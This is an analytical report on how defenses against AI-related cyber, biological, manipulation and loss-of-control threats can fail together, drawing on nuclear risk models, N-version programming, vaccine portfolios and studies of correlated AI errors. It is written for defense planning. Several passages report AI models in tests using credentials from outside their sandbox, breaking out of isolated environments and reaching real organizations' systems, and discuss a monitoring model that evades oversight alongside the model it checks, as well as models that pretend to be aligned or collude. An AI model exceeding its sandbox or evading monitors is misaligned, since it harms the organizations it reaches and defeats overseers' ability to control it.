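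Loss of control can resemble either an accident or an attack. An AI agent that misreads an instruction and deletes a database has had an accident, and preventing that error won't make it look for another. An agent that keeps pursuing a goal when blocked is more like an attacker, because it may try one route after another until it finds the weakest. For example, some models in Anthropic's sandbox tests used files or credentials from outside the sandbox when they could not complete a task inside it. An agent like this can make the defenses around it a weakest-link system. But it would switch between ways out, not between the four threats, so better DNA screening would not make it more likely to escape unless it had some use for pathogens.

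### Does one breach defeat every other defense?

Some writers on AI risk argue that a defense fails if an attacker wins in any one domain where winning is enough for a takeover, however strong the defense is elsewhere. If this were true of all four threats, society would face Clark and Konrad's problem, and protecting three domains well would achieve little if the fourth were open to attack.

The argument is correct, but only because it assumes that breaching the domain is enough for a takeover, and most breaches are not. If ransomware shuts down one hospital, others can still treat patients. A manipulation campaign may change an election without weakening quarantine or network security. But a contagious pathogen can spread from one city to the whole world, and an AI system that copies itself to outside servers could go on to attack other domains.

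A planner can include this difference by estimating two probabilities for each threat: the chance p that it gets through its defenses, and the chance q that the breach then spreads until it destroys everything. If the threats are independent, the chance of total disaster is

1 − (1 − p₁q₁)(1 − p₂q₂)(1 − p₃q₃)(1 − p₄q₄)

| Threat | Chance of a breach (p) | Chance that a breach spreads to everything (q) | p × q |
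|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Biological attack | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Manipulation | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Loss of control | 10% | 50% | 5% |

The chance of total disaster here is 7.1%. It would be 34.4% if every breach spread to everything, as in the weakest-link argument. All four breaches are equally likely, but nearly all of the 7.1% comes from biological attack and loss of control.

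The figure for cyberattack could be too low, because a breach can create threats in another domain, for example by giving thieves a model's weights or helping an AI system escape. If including these threats raised q for cyberattack from 1% to 20%, cyber defense would matter as much as biological defense in this calculation.

Halving q has the same effect as halving p, since only their product enters the formula. Separate networks and quarantine can therefore protect against total disaster as effectively as defenses that prevent the first breach. They also reduce the harm from breaches that would never have become total.

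## How much protection is lost when layers of defense fail together?

Backup layers protect best when they fail for different reasons. In the earlier example, two layers that each fail 10% of the time fail together 1% of the time if they are independent, and 5% of the time if they share a weakness. Nuclear engineers have spent decades trying to measure this difference. (The numbers in this section's examples are invented unless a source is named.)

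The usual strategy is defense in depth, putting several layers between a hazard and the public so that protection doesn't depend on any single layer. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) recommends it to AI developers, adapting a definition from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which calls for "multiple independent and redundant layers of defense."

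Layers of defense are hard to make independent. Ee and colleagues describe a 1961 accident in which an American B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs. One of them began its detonation process. It had four safety mechanisms, but the fall disengaged one and the breakup of the aircraft made two others useless, so only a low-voltage switch prevented a catastrophe. Multiplying four small failure probabilities would have given far too low an estimate of the risk.

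### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to estimate such a risk is the beta-factor model. It divides each layer's failures into two parts. A share β comes from common causes that strike every layer at once, and the rest come from causes particular to that layer. If each of n layers fails with probability p, then

chance that all n layers fail ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

The first term is the chance of a common-cause failure, and the second is the chance that every layer happens to fail for its own reasons. (The sum is approximate because it counts twice the small chance that both happen.)

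If three layers each fail 10% of the time and β = 0.1, common causes disable all three layers 1% of the time, and each layer also fails for its own reasons 9% of the time. The chance that all three fail is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.07%. If the layers were independent, it would be 0.1³, or 0.1%.

| Number of layers | Independent (β = 0) | β = 0.05 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
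| 2 | 1% | 1.40% | 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.59% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.51% | 1.01% |

When β is 0.1, common causes disable all the layers at once 1% of the time, so adding layers cannot bring the risk below 1%. With three layers, adding a fourth lowers the risk only from 1.07% to 1.01%, while halving β lowers it to 0.59%. Halving β helps more in this case because common causes account for more than 90% of the risk. With only two layers, adding a third helps more, lowering the risk from 1.81% to 1.07%, while halving β lowers it only to 1.40%.

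Suppose an attack is certain to come and would do 1,000 units of harm if it got through all three layers. With β = 0.1, the expected harm is 10.7 units. A fourth layer would prevent about 0.7 of those units, and halving β would prevent about 4.9. A planner who wrongly assumed independence would value the fourth layer at 0.9 units, which is close to the true value, but would estimate the expected harm with three layers at only 1 unit and see no reason to spend anything on making the layers more independent.

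A weak correlation is enough to cause this error. The formula used earlier for two catastrophes gives a correlation of only 0.09 between the failures of any two of these layers, yet a triple failure is more than ten times as likely as it would be if the layers failed independently.

Making each layer more reliable may not help much either. Suppose better testing reduces the failures particular to each layer from 9% to 4% but leaves the common causes at 1%. Each layer now fails half as often, but all three still fail together 1.01% of the time, and β has doubled from 0.1 to 0.2. To lower the risk further, the planner has to look for what the layers have in common, such as a design, an installation crew, a maintenance schedule or a room that could flood.

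### Where the nuclear industry gets its figures

The NRC and Idaho National Laboratory maintain a database of common-cause failures at American commercial nuclear plants. Their staff identify these failures in plant records, classify them and use them to estimate the parameters of risk models. One parameter, β, is in the simplest case the fraction of a component's failures that came from common causes. If 10 of the 200 recorded failures in a group of pumps came from common causes, β would be 0.05.

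PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page in an engineering software manual, explains that the beta-factor model assumes a common cause disables the whole group. This can exaggerate the danger, because a badly trained maintenance worker might damage only two pumps out of three. The NRC handbook on modeling failures therefore also covers the alpha-factor model, which uses the fraction of failure events that disable exactly one component, exactly two, and so on.

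Suppose that in the three-layer example, half of each layer's common-cause failures affect all three layers and the other half affect only two. The chance that all three fail then falls from 1.07% to about 0.64%.

Planners can't apply a nuclear β directly to AI defenses. The NRC's figures come from the operating records of many plants, whereas defenses against AI threats are new and change often. An engineer also has to decide which components could share a cause of failure. According to NRC guidance, such groups usually consist of components with a similar purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, and uncertainty about how to model them can lead to overestimates of common-cause failure. With AI defenses, planners could easily underestimate it instead, because they might not think to group the hospital and the DNA company described earlier, which used the same software for different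 purposes.

The biggest difference from pumps is that AI defenses can face attackers who look for shared flaws. If chance events trigger a shared flaw 1% of the time, an attacker who discovers it may be able to trigger it every time. A β estimated from accident records could then be far too low. The model is more useful for comparing the benefit of adding a layer with that of making the layers more independent, over a range of plausible values of β, than for predicting how often AI defenses will fail.

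### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Separate teams can build layers that fail together even if they share no equipment or staff. The best evidence comes from N-version programming, a method for making software more reliable. Several people write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority answer. The method gives its full benefit only if the versions fail independently.

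Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Working from the same specification, students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote programs that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 finished programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a program they had already tested heavily.

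Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst gave wrong results in less than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 127 expected if they had failed independently at the same individual rates. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Knight and Leveson estimated that about half of the 45 faults they found involved more than one program. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, assuming the comparisons were equivalent. They are in exact mathematics, but computer rounding made some borderline answers wrong. Separating the students did not prevent such overlaps, since the shared faults involved programs from both universities. Experience did not prevent them either, since the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

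Backup versions still helped a great deal. A single program failed in about 700 cases per million on average, while a group of three that voted failed in about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed in only about 1 case per million, so a buyer who assumed independence would have greatly overestimated the protection.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They said that the students who wrote the programs had followed a casual process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the task was too small to allow much diversity. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the students had tested their programs before the acceptance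 tests, and that these programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, where failure rates were available. They also pointed out that their critics had counted identical faults without testing statistically whether failures coincided, although programs can fail on the same input because of different mistakes.

A stricter process might well have produced programs with fewer failures, but those failures would not necessarily have been independent. The beta-factor example shows that β can rise while reliability improves, and Knight and Leveson suggested that testing may catch unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. The strongest evidence on their side is a later NASA experiment with 20 programs, where an analysis by a team that included one of the critics also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. Still, Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion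 to the task they had studied and did not claim that N-version programming never works.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that programs fail independently when failures are extremely rare. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 cases, and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in 100 million cases. An engineer would need to run about 300 million tests without a joint failure to be 95% confident that the joint rate was no higher than that.

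N-version programming, which uses many versions of the same program, used to be too expensive for most purposes. Language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with the method again. The lower cost does not make the versions' failures any more independent.

### Some cases are hard for everyone

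Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs written separately could fail together. Let θ be the share of all programmers whose programs would fail on a particular input. It may be zero for an easy input and high for a difficult one. If two programmers work independently, the chance that both programs fail on that input is θ². Averaged over all inputs,

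chance that both fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Assuming independence gives only the first term. The second term is zero only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

The same reasoning applies to any defense that faces both easy and hard attacks. Suppose two companies build systems that detect intruders, and each system misses 10% of attacks. If all attacks are equally hard, 1% get past both systems. Now suppose 80% of attacks are easy and both systems always catch them, while each system has a 50% chance of missing any hard attack. Each system still misses 10% of attacks overall, but 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%, get past both. This can happen even if the companies share no code, staff or suppliers.

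Extra layers have a different effect here than in the beta-factor model. A third detector of the same quality would lower the share of attacks that get through from 5% to 2.5%, and a fourth would lower it to 1.25%, because each has some chance of catching a hard attack. If every detector always missed the same attacks, adding more would not help. A planner therefore needs to know whether the existing layers fail together because some attacks are hard to catch or because the layers share a flaw that any added copy would also have.

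Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case with programs that failed on 0.02% of inputs on average. If the programs failed independently, five of them voting by majority would fail less than once in a billion inputs. When some inputs were harder than others, it took seventeen programs to reach the same reliability. If 60% of programmers get a certain kind of input wrong, a larger group is even more likely to have a wrong majority. The same problem applies to a system that blocks a user only if most of its detectors agree, but not to layers that can each stop an attack alone.

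Planners can reduce this loss by choosing layers that miss different attacks. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that deliberately developing software versions by different methods makes them less likely to fail together. In theory, they can fail together even less often than if their failures were independent. For example, suppose half of all attacks use stolen passwords and half use software flaws. One detector misses 20% of the password attacks and none of the others, while a second misses 20% of the software attacks and none of the others. Each misses 10% of attacks overall, but no attack gets past both. A second layer's overall failure rate therefore matters less than how well it handles the attacks that the first layer misses.

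### How vaccine planners allowed for shared failure

During the COVID-19 pandemic, economists applied this kind of reasoning to a large public budget. Governments had to choose which vaccines to build factories for before knowing which would work. One successful vaccine could protect everyone, as in the best-shot case, but vaccines based on the same technology could fail together.

Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021) modeled the choice in *Preparing for a Pandemic*. In their model, a vaccine succeeds only if nothing goes wrong at any of four levels. The table gives the probabilities they used in August 2020, based on historical data and discussions with experts.

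| Level | Chance that nothing goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Any vaccine against this virus | 90% |
| The platform, meaning the basic technology | 80% for established platforms, 60% for RNA, 40% for DNA |
| The subcategory within the platform | 80% |
| The individual candidate | 50% in phase 3 trials, 32% in phase 2, 23% in phase 1, 14% before human trials |

A phase 3 candidate on an established platform therefore had a 28.8% chance of success (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5). Success included quickly manufacturing the vaccine on a large scale, so a safe and effective vaccine could still count as a failure.

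Their probabilities imply the following chances that at least one vaccine in a portfolio succeeds, if every candidate is in phase 3.

| Portfolio | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| One candidate on an established platform | 28.8% |
| Two candidates in the same subcategory of an established platform | 43.2% |
| One on an established platform and one RNA candidate | 43.5% |
| Two on different established platforms | 48.4% |
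| Six in the same subcategory of an established platform | 56.7% |
| Two viral-vector, two protein and two RNA candidates, each pair in one subcategory | 74.4% |

An RNA vaccine candidate had only a 21.6% chance of success, because no RNA vaccine had been approved for people before the pandemic. Yet as a second purchase, it was worth slightly more than a candidate with a 28.8% chance from the same subcategory as the first purchase. A planner who ranked candidates by their individual chances of success would have chosen the wrong second candidate.

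A government that bought candidates from only one subcategory had at most a 57.6% chance (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8) of getting a vaccine, no matter how many it bought. Spreading the money over more platforms could raise that limit to almost 90%, but no higher, because there was a 10% chance that no vaccine against the virus would work. Protecting against that risk would have required other measures, such as treatments.

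After weighing costs and benefits, Ahuja and colleagues recommended that the United States invest in 27 vaccine candidates and Chile in 12. Richer countries had more to gain financially from ending the pandemic sooner. Most of the expected benefit came from the first half of the recommended budget, which was worth $109 per person worldwide, compared with $137 for the full budget.

Increasing the correlation between vaccines in the same subcategory raised the recommended number of candidates for the United States from 27 to 30. The change as described would also have raised a phase 3 candidate's chance of success from 28.8% to 32.4%, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of correlation. But in another calculation, higher chances of success alone reduced the number to 25. Correlation is therefore the more likely reason for the increase. It makes a second vaccine of the same type less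 valuable, which gives buyers more reason to choose different types.

The US government's program, Operation Warp Speed, supported a much smaller portfolio of six main candidates on three platforms. Moderna's and Pfizer-BioNTech's vaccines used RNA, AstraZeneca's and Johnson & Johnson's used viral vectors, and Novavax's and Sanofi-GSK's used proteins. The last row of the table shows this arrangement, although not all six were in phase 3 in August 2020. The candidates also received different kinds of support. The government promised Pfizer only that it would buy finished doses, and the company paid for its factories at its own risk.

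Ahuja and colleagues estimated that the United States paid in advance for capacity to make 450 million courses of successful vaccine a year, when it should have paid for 1.05 billion, and that the shortfall lost $167 billion in benefits. They had advised high-income countries to spend $100 billion or more in total. One of them, the economist Alex Tabarrok, recalled in Marginal Revolution's *Preparing for a Pandemic* (2021) that their advice to governments met "sticker shock" everywhere.

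In the end, several vaccines succeeded, including both RNA candidates, and by January 2021 only one that had received substantial investment had definitely failed. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated the chance of success or the correlation, or the world may have been lucky. One pandemic is not enough to tell which explanation is right. High correlation would have made it more likely that many vaccines worked, but also that almost none did, and a government choosing in the summer of 2020 had to prepare for both outcomes.

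## What could disable defenses against several AI threats at once?

The vaccine planners could look up which candidates used the same technology. Defenders against AI threats often can't do the equivalent. A hospital and a DNA company may buy software from different suppliers without knowing that both suppliers use the same AI model. Their defenses may also depend on the same cloud provider or the same emergency staff. (Numbers without a named source are again illustrations.)

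### Different developers, similar mistakes

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, products in health care, finance, education and other fields rely on a small number of AI models, so a fault in one model can spread to everything built on it. Among defenses, this shared reliance is best documented in cybersecurity. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes how one family of models may now write a company's software, guard it and search it for flaws.

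Buying models from different developers could solve the problem only if those models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this using models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University. For each pair of models, the paper measured how often both picked the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong.

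| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if models guessed at random | 13% | 33% |
| Extra agreement if both models have the same developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |

In the last row, which adjusts for other differences between models, such as accuracy, switching developers appears to remove only a small part of the overlap. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with others about 5.5 points more often. Models from different companies can also make nearly identical errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

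Random guessing is a low standard of comparison, since some wrong answers are tempting to anyone. The figures also leave out how often two models err on the same question, which is what matters for a screening tool that can only accept or refuse an order. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that includes this. Its simplest version is

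similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If two independent models are each right 90% of the time, both are right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.09/0.18, or 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to allow for how confident each model is. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes.

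A buyer may be able to find models that differ more. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the writing of 38 models by compressing pairs of answers together. If two answers share many patterns, the combined file is hardly larger than one answer compressed alone. After removing the effect of which characters the answers contained, they found that this similarity modestly predicted shared mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance, shared mistakes averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different, so even the most different pairs failed together more often than chance would predict. Comparing what the answers meant was almost no help in predicting shared mistakes. They did not test whether a system built from dissimilar models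 is safer.

The harm from this overlap depends on how a system combines the models' answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A screening system that lets any one model stop an order would therefore miss far fewer dangerous orders than one that takes a vote, but it would also stop more harmless ones. All 15 models still failed on 1.6% of the questions, whereas 15 independent models that were each right only half the time would all fail on about 0.003%.

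Different AI models also make some of the same mistakes when they write software. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interceptor experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They used 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the same kind of 200-case acceptance test. In a million further cases, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many of the programs made the same geometric error, calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

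Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and the other two programs in any group of three can outvote it. Voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three share, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

Governments that use AI to anticipate threats could also lose independent warnings. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. By the formula for portfolio variance, averaging three forecasts with that correlation would leave 85% of the error variance of a single forecast. At a correlation of 0.2, within the range Spiro cites for people,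 it would leave 47%. This comparison probably overstates the difference, because the figure for people comes from other research and because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. For example, two forecasters who always said 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any particular bias.

### When one model checks another

Companies also use AI models to check the work of other AI models. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge answers from 39 others and found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model from Meta 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The experiment can't prove that similarity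 caused the favorable scores, but it gives buyers reason to doubt that just any second model will be an adequate checker.

Ghanem proposes a way to measure the problem directly:

coincident-failure ratio = share of the builder's own flaws that the checker misses / share of independently planted flaws that it misses

Suppose an AI model puts a security flaw into 20% of the programs it writes. A checker misses 10% of the flaws that outsiders plant as a test, but it is three times as likely to miss the model's own flaws, at 30%. So 6% of programs contain an undetected flaw, compared with the 2% someone would expect from the test. Ghanem hypothesizes more broadly that models fail together when they build, guard and test the same software, but nobody has yet measured this across all three jobs.

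Loss of control adds a further difficulty because the model that misbehaves may also be the one doing the monitoring. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that the AI system running a company's network starts to evade oversight, and that its monitor misses 10% of ordinary misconduct. If the two were unrelated, the chance of undetected evasion would be 0.1%. But if the monitor is a copy of the same model, whatever made the first copy evade oversight could affect the second. If the monitor then missed 80% of misconduct, the chance would rise to 0.8%. A planner who multiplies averages misses this increase, which is the covariance between threat and defense. The same misbehavior could also weaken defenses against other threats if those defenses run on that model.

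A checker that works differently avoids much of this. Ghanem argues that programs that test code against fixed rules, and mathematical proofs that code meets its specification, can restore independence for the kinds of flaw they cover. In biology, a program that compares DNA orders with a fixed list of dangerous sequences would keep working if a language model became unreliable. It would miss dangerous sequences not on the list, so it could be useful to run it alongside an AI screening tool that looks for unfamiliar ones.

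### Shared weaknesses in alignment

Two models with different designs and training data can still share a weakness if their developers used similar alignment techniques, which are methods for making models behave as intended. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined seven of these techniques and asked which of seven conditions might cause each to fail.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions in which it may fail |
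|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favors the kind they rate highly | 5 of 7 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Another AI model does the rating, following written principles | 6 of 7 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may learn to outperform it | 6 of 7 |
| AI debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5 of 7, 1 unclear |
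| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change patterns inside the model linked to traits such as honesty | 2 of 7 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AI systems, and a stronger one learns from the combined result | 2 of 7 |
| Scientist AI | A new kind of system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1 of 7, 2 unclear |

The first three techniques are relatively cheap and fit the way developers already train models. They share five of the seven conditions:

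- AI capability becomes extreme or advances in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Training on a narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in general.
- Checking an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- A model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

The other two conditions are collusion between AI systems and a cost so high that developers avoid the technique. Collusion can defeat the second and third techniques but not the first, human feedback, which relies on human raters. So every condition on this list that could defeat human feedback could also defeat AI feedback, and adding AI feedback to human feedback would not close any of these gaps.

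Debate and representation engineering are a better combination because they share only one failure condition in the table, dangerous behavior in new situations. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on using them together, though they know of no highly capable general system trained by debate. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure conditions in the table, but both are expensive. Private developers that adopted either one might fall behind competitors, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects would be better placed to try them. This could be a reason for a funder to support techniques that companies neglect.

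Dung and Mai reached these counts by reasoning rather than experiment, and they call their analysis exploratory. It is also inconsistent in places. The table marks iterated amplification as safe from early deception and collusion, but the text says it may be prone to both, which would raise its count from two to four. Two techniques' failures may also be uncorrelated even if the same condition could defeat both, because that condition may never arise or may defeat only one of them. The analysis covers only loss of control, so its results matter for the other threats to the extent that network defense and DNA screening come to depend on models trained with these techniques.

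### Shared suppliers and infrastructure

A software mistake in one defensive product can disrupt many organizations at once. On July 19, 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed customers' Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. Many belonged to large organizations, so airlines canceled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations and some American emergency call centers lost service. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated the direct loss to Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft at $5.4 billion. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many computers by hand.

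Cloud providers create the same kind of dependence. In October 2025, a failure at Amazon Web Services disrupted many unrelated businesses along with Signal, a messaging app that an emergency team might use if its own email failed. A month later, an outage at Cloudflare, which protects and delivers websites, made X and ChatGPT unavailable to many users. Cloudflare traced the outage to an oversized file used by its bot-detection system, so a security tool caused the disruption, as it had with CrowdStrike.

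AI developers had a common-cause failure of their own in 2026. Several of them hire Irregular, a company that tests how well AI models can hack. A configuration problem left some of its supposedly isolated tests connected to the internet. As Hamit (2026) reports in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test*, Anthropic disclosed in July that three of its models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during such tests. OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar incidents within a week. Anthropic's models believed that the real systems they reached were part of the exercise, and they mostly used basic techniques. (The break-in at Hugging Face was a separate matter, in which OpenAI's models exploited an unknown flaw to get out of an isolated environment.)

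Containment failed at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta because of one contractor, Irregular. An outsider might have counted the three developers' containment as three independent defenses, since the companies have separate models and safety teams. Irregular described the incidents as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" and declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients, according to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026).

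None of this disabled a defense against biological attack or manipulation. But developers use test results to decide which safeguards a model needs. If a contractor tested for several dangerous abilities and its methods consistently understated them, several developers could release poorly protected models at about the same time. The threats could then rise while the defenses weakened.

### One attack can weaken another defense

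Defenses can also fail together without sharing a supplier, because an attack on one may damage another. The UK's National Audit Office found that the worldwide WannaCry ransomware attack in May 2017 disrupted at least 80 of the 236 hospital and other health trusts in England, even though it was not aimed at hospitals. Of these trusts, 34 had infected computers, and the other 46 were disrupted for reasons such as switching off email and other systems as a precaution. The health service canceled an estimated 19,000 appointments, and in five areas some emergency patients had to travel farther for treatment.

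A hospital that cannot open patient records or receive test results is worse at detecting and treating an outbreak. But the damage from WannaCry was limited. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) found that infected hospitals admitted about 6% fewer patients than usual during the attack week, with no measurable increase in deaths. On the first day, a researcher found a way to stop the ransomware from spreading. WannaCry shows that a cyberattack can weaken medical defenses, but it gives little idea of how badly a longer attack would weaken them during a pandemic.

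Manipulation can weaken biological defense too. Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues (2021) ran a randomized experiment in the UK and the United States in September 2020, before any COVID-19 vaccine was publicly available. In each country, about 3,000 people saw misinformation about the vaccines from social media and about 1,000 saw factual posts. Compared with the factual posts, misinformation reduced the share who said they would definitely accept a vaccine by 6.2 percentage points in the UK and 6.4 points in the United States.

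A drop of that size can decide whether an outbreak grows. Suppose that each infected person would infect three others if nobody were immune, and that the vaccine prevents all infection. If 70% of people are vaccinated, each case leads to 3 × 0.30 = 0.9 new cases, and the outbreak shrinks. At 64%, each case leads to 1.08 new cases, and the outbreak grows. But Loomba and colleagues measured what people said just after one exposure and did not follow them to see whether they got vaccinated. AI also did not produce the posts. An attacker who combined a pathogen with a persuasive campaign could do more damage than the experiment suggests, or much less if people forgot the posts within a few weeks.

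Responding to one threat can also disable defenses against others. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) considers how governments might stop an AI system that has escaped human control. Mild incidents would call for closer monitoring or isolating particular computers. More serious ones could require shutting down networks or data centers, or, in the most extreme cases, cutting electric power. A network shutdown would also cut off remote security monitoring and online DNA screening, and a power cut could shut down hospitals. Someone planning cyber or biological defenses separately would have no reason to expect a network shutdown or power cut.

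Gruetzemacher therefore recommends preparing society for the shutdown, for example by protecting food and drug supplies and adding backup power. Leaders would be more willing to order a shutdown if they expected people to get through it safely. A hospital generator bought for this purpose would also help after a cyberattack on the grid.

### Staff, leaders and public trust

Emergency plans for different threats often rely on the same people. Suppose a country has 200 specialists who can coordinate a national emergency. Its pandemic plan needs 150 of them and its cyber plan needs 120. An auditor who checked each plan separately would find enough staff, but the country would be 70 people short if both emergencies happened at once. Training another 70 people would help more than paying for more detailed plans, which would not reduce the shortage. The country could also prepare some of the work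 so that people in other jobs could do it.

Leadership can also be scarce. The National Audit Office found that the health department had a plan for cyberattacks before WannaCry but had not tested it locally, and that it was not immediately clear who should lead the response when the attack came. Several AI emergencies at once would make that confusion more likely, since the same few ministers might have to decide whether to close schools, disconnect networks and order an AI company to shut down a model.

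Public trust affects even more defenses. Quarantine works only if people stay home, and warnings about fake videos work only if people believe whoever issues them. If a government wrongly blames a foreign country for a cyberattack, fewer people may follow its advice in the next outbreak. This link is plausible, but nobody has a good measure of how much trust one such mistake would destroy or how far the loss would spread to other agencies.

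### When a shared defense is worth the risk

Many small hospitals and DNA suppliers can't afford to build their own defensive tools, and a shared one may be much better than what each would otherwise have. Ghanem describes a 2025 contest run by DARPA, a research agency of the US military, in which systems looked for software flaws without human help. They found 54 of the 63 flaws the organizers had planted, along with 18 previously unknown flaws in real software, at an average cost of about $152 per task. A government that required every organization to use a different tool would lose much of that saving.

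Sharing a contractor also speeds up learning. Meta found out about its model's break-in because Irregular told it, and a contractor that fixes its test setup can fix it for every client. According to Cyprus Mail's *Meta AI model hacks company during cybersecurity test* (2026), Irregular is preparing a paper on how to run such tests safely, which could help companies that are not its clients.

Whether these advantages outweigh the danger of joint failure depends on the harm it would do. Suppose defenses against two different threats each use their own tool, and each tool fails 5% of the time, independently of the other. If the owners pooled their money, they could buy one better tool that fails 2% of the time, but both defenses would then fail together. One failure costs 100 units, and a double failure costs D units. The expected losses are

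separate tools: 0.095 × 100 + 0.0025 × D

shared tool: 0.02 × D

If the losses add up, D is 200. The shared tool is then better, with an expected loss of 4 units compared with 10. It remains better until a double failure causes about 5.4 times the loss of a single one.

Attackers make a shared tool less attractive. If an attacker has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that disables any particular tool, the separate tools each fail 14.5% of the time and the shared one fails 11.8% of the time. The shared tool is now the worse choice if a double failure causes more than about 2.6 times the loss of a single one. The attacker also has more reason to study the shared tool, because one flaw would disable both defenses. If the extra effort raised the chance of finding a flaw in it from 10% to 15%, separate tools would be better even if a double failure caused only twice the loss of a single one. Their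 expected loss would be 29 units, compared with 33.4 for the shared tool.

A shared tool is also less dangerous if people notice quickly when it fails. CrowdStrike's customers knew within minutes that their computers had crashed, but a screening model that stopped recognizing one kind of dangerous DNA might keep approving orders for it for months. Regular tests with harmless decoy orders would reveal the failure sooner, provided someone other than the model's developer designed them.

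Some changes reduce the risk of sharing a tool while keeping the savings. After its 2024 failure, CrowdStrike said it would release such updates in stages, so that a fault would reach a small group of computers first. In the beta-factor model, this lowers β without adding a layer. Organizations can also practice working without the shared tool, as a hospital does when it rehearses with paper records. If the budget allows a second tool, it should usually be another layer against the same threat, as in the earlier example of the two software companies.

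Funders could start by requiring every organization they support to list the AI models, cloud providers and contractors it depends on, including those its suppliers use. Comparing the lists would cost far less than buying duplicate systems. If three developers had sent their lists to the same funder in early 2026, all three would have included Irregular.

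## Why did diversification fail in financial crises and catastrophe insurance?

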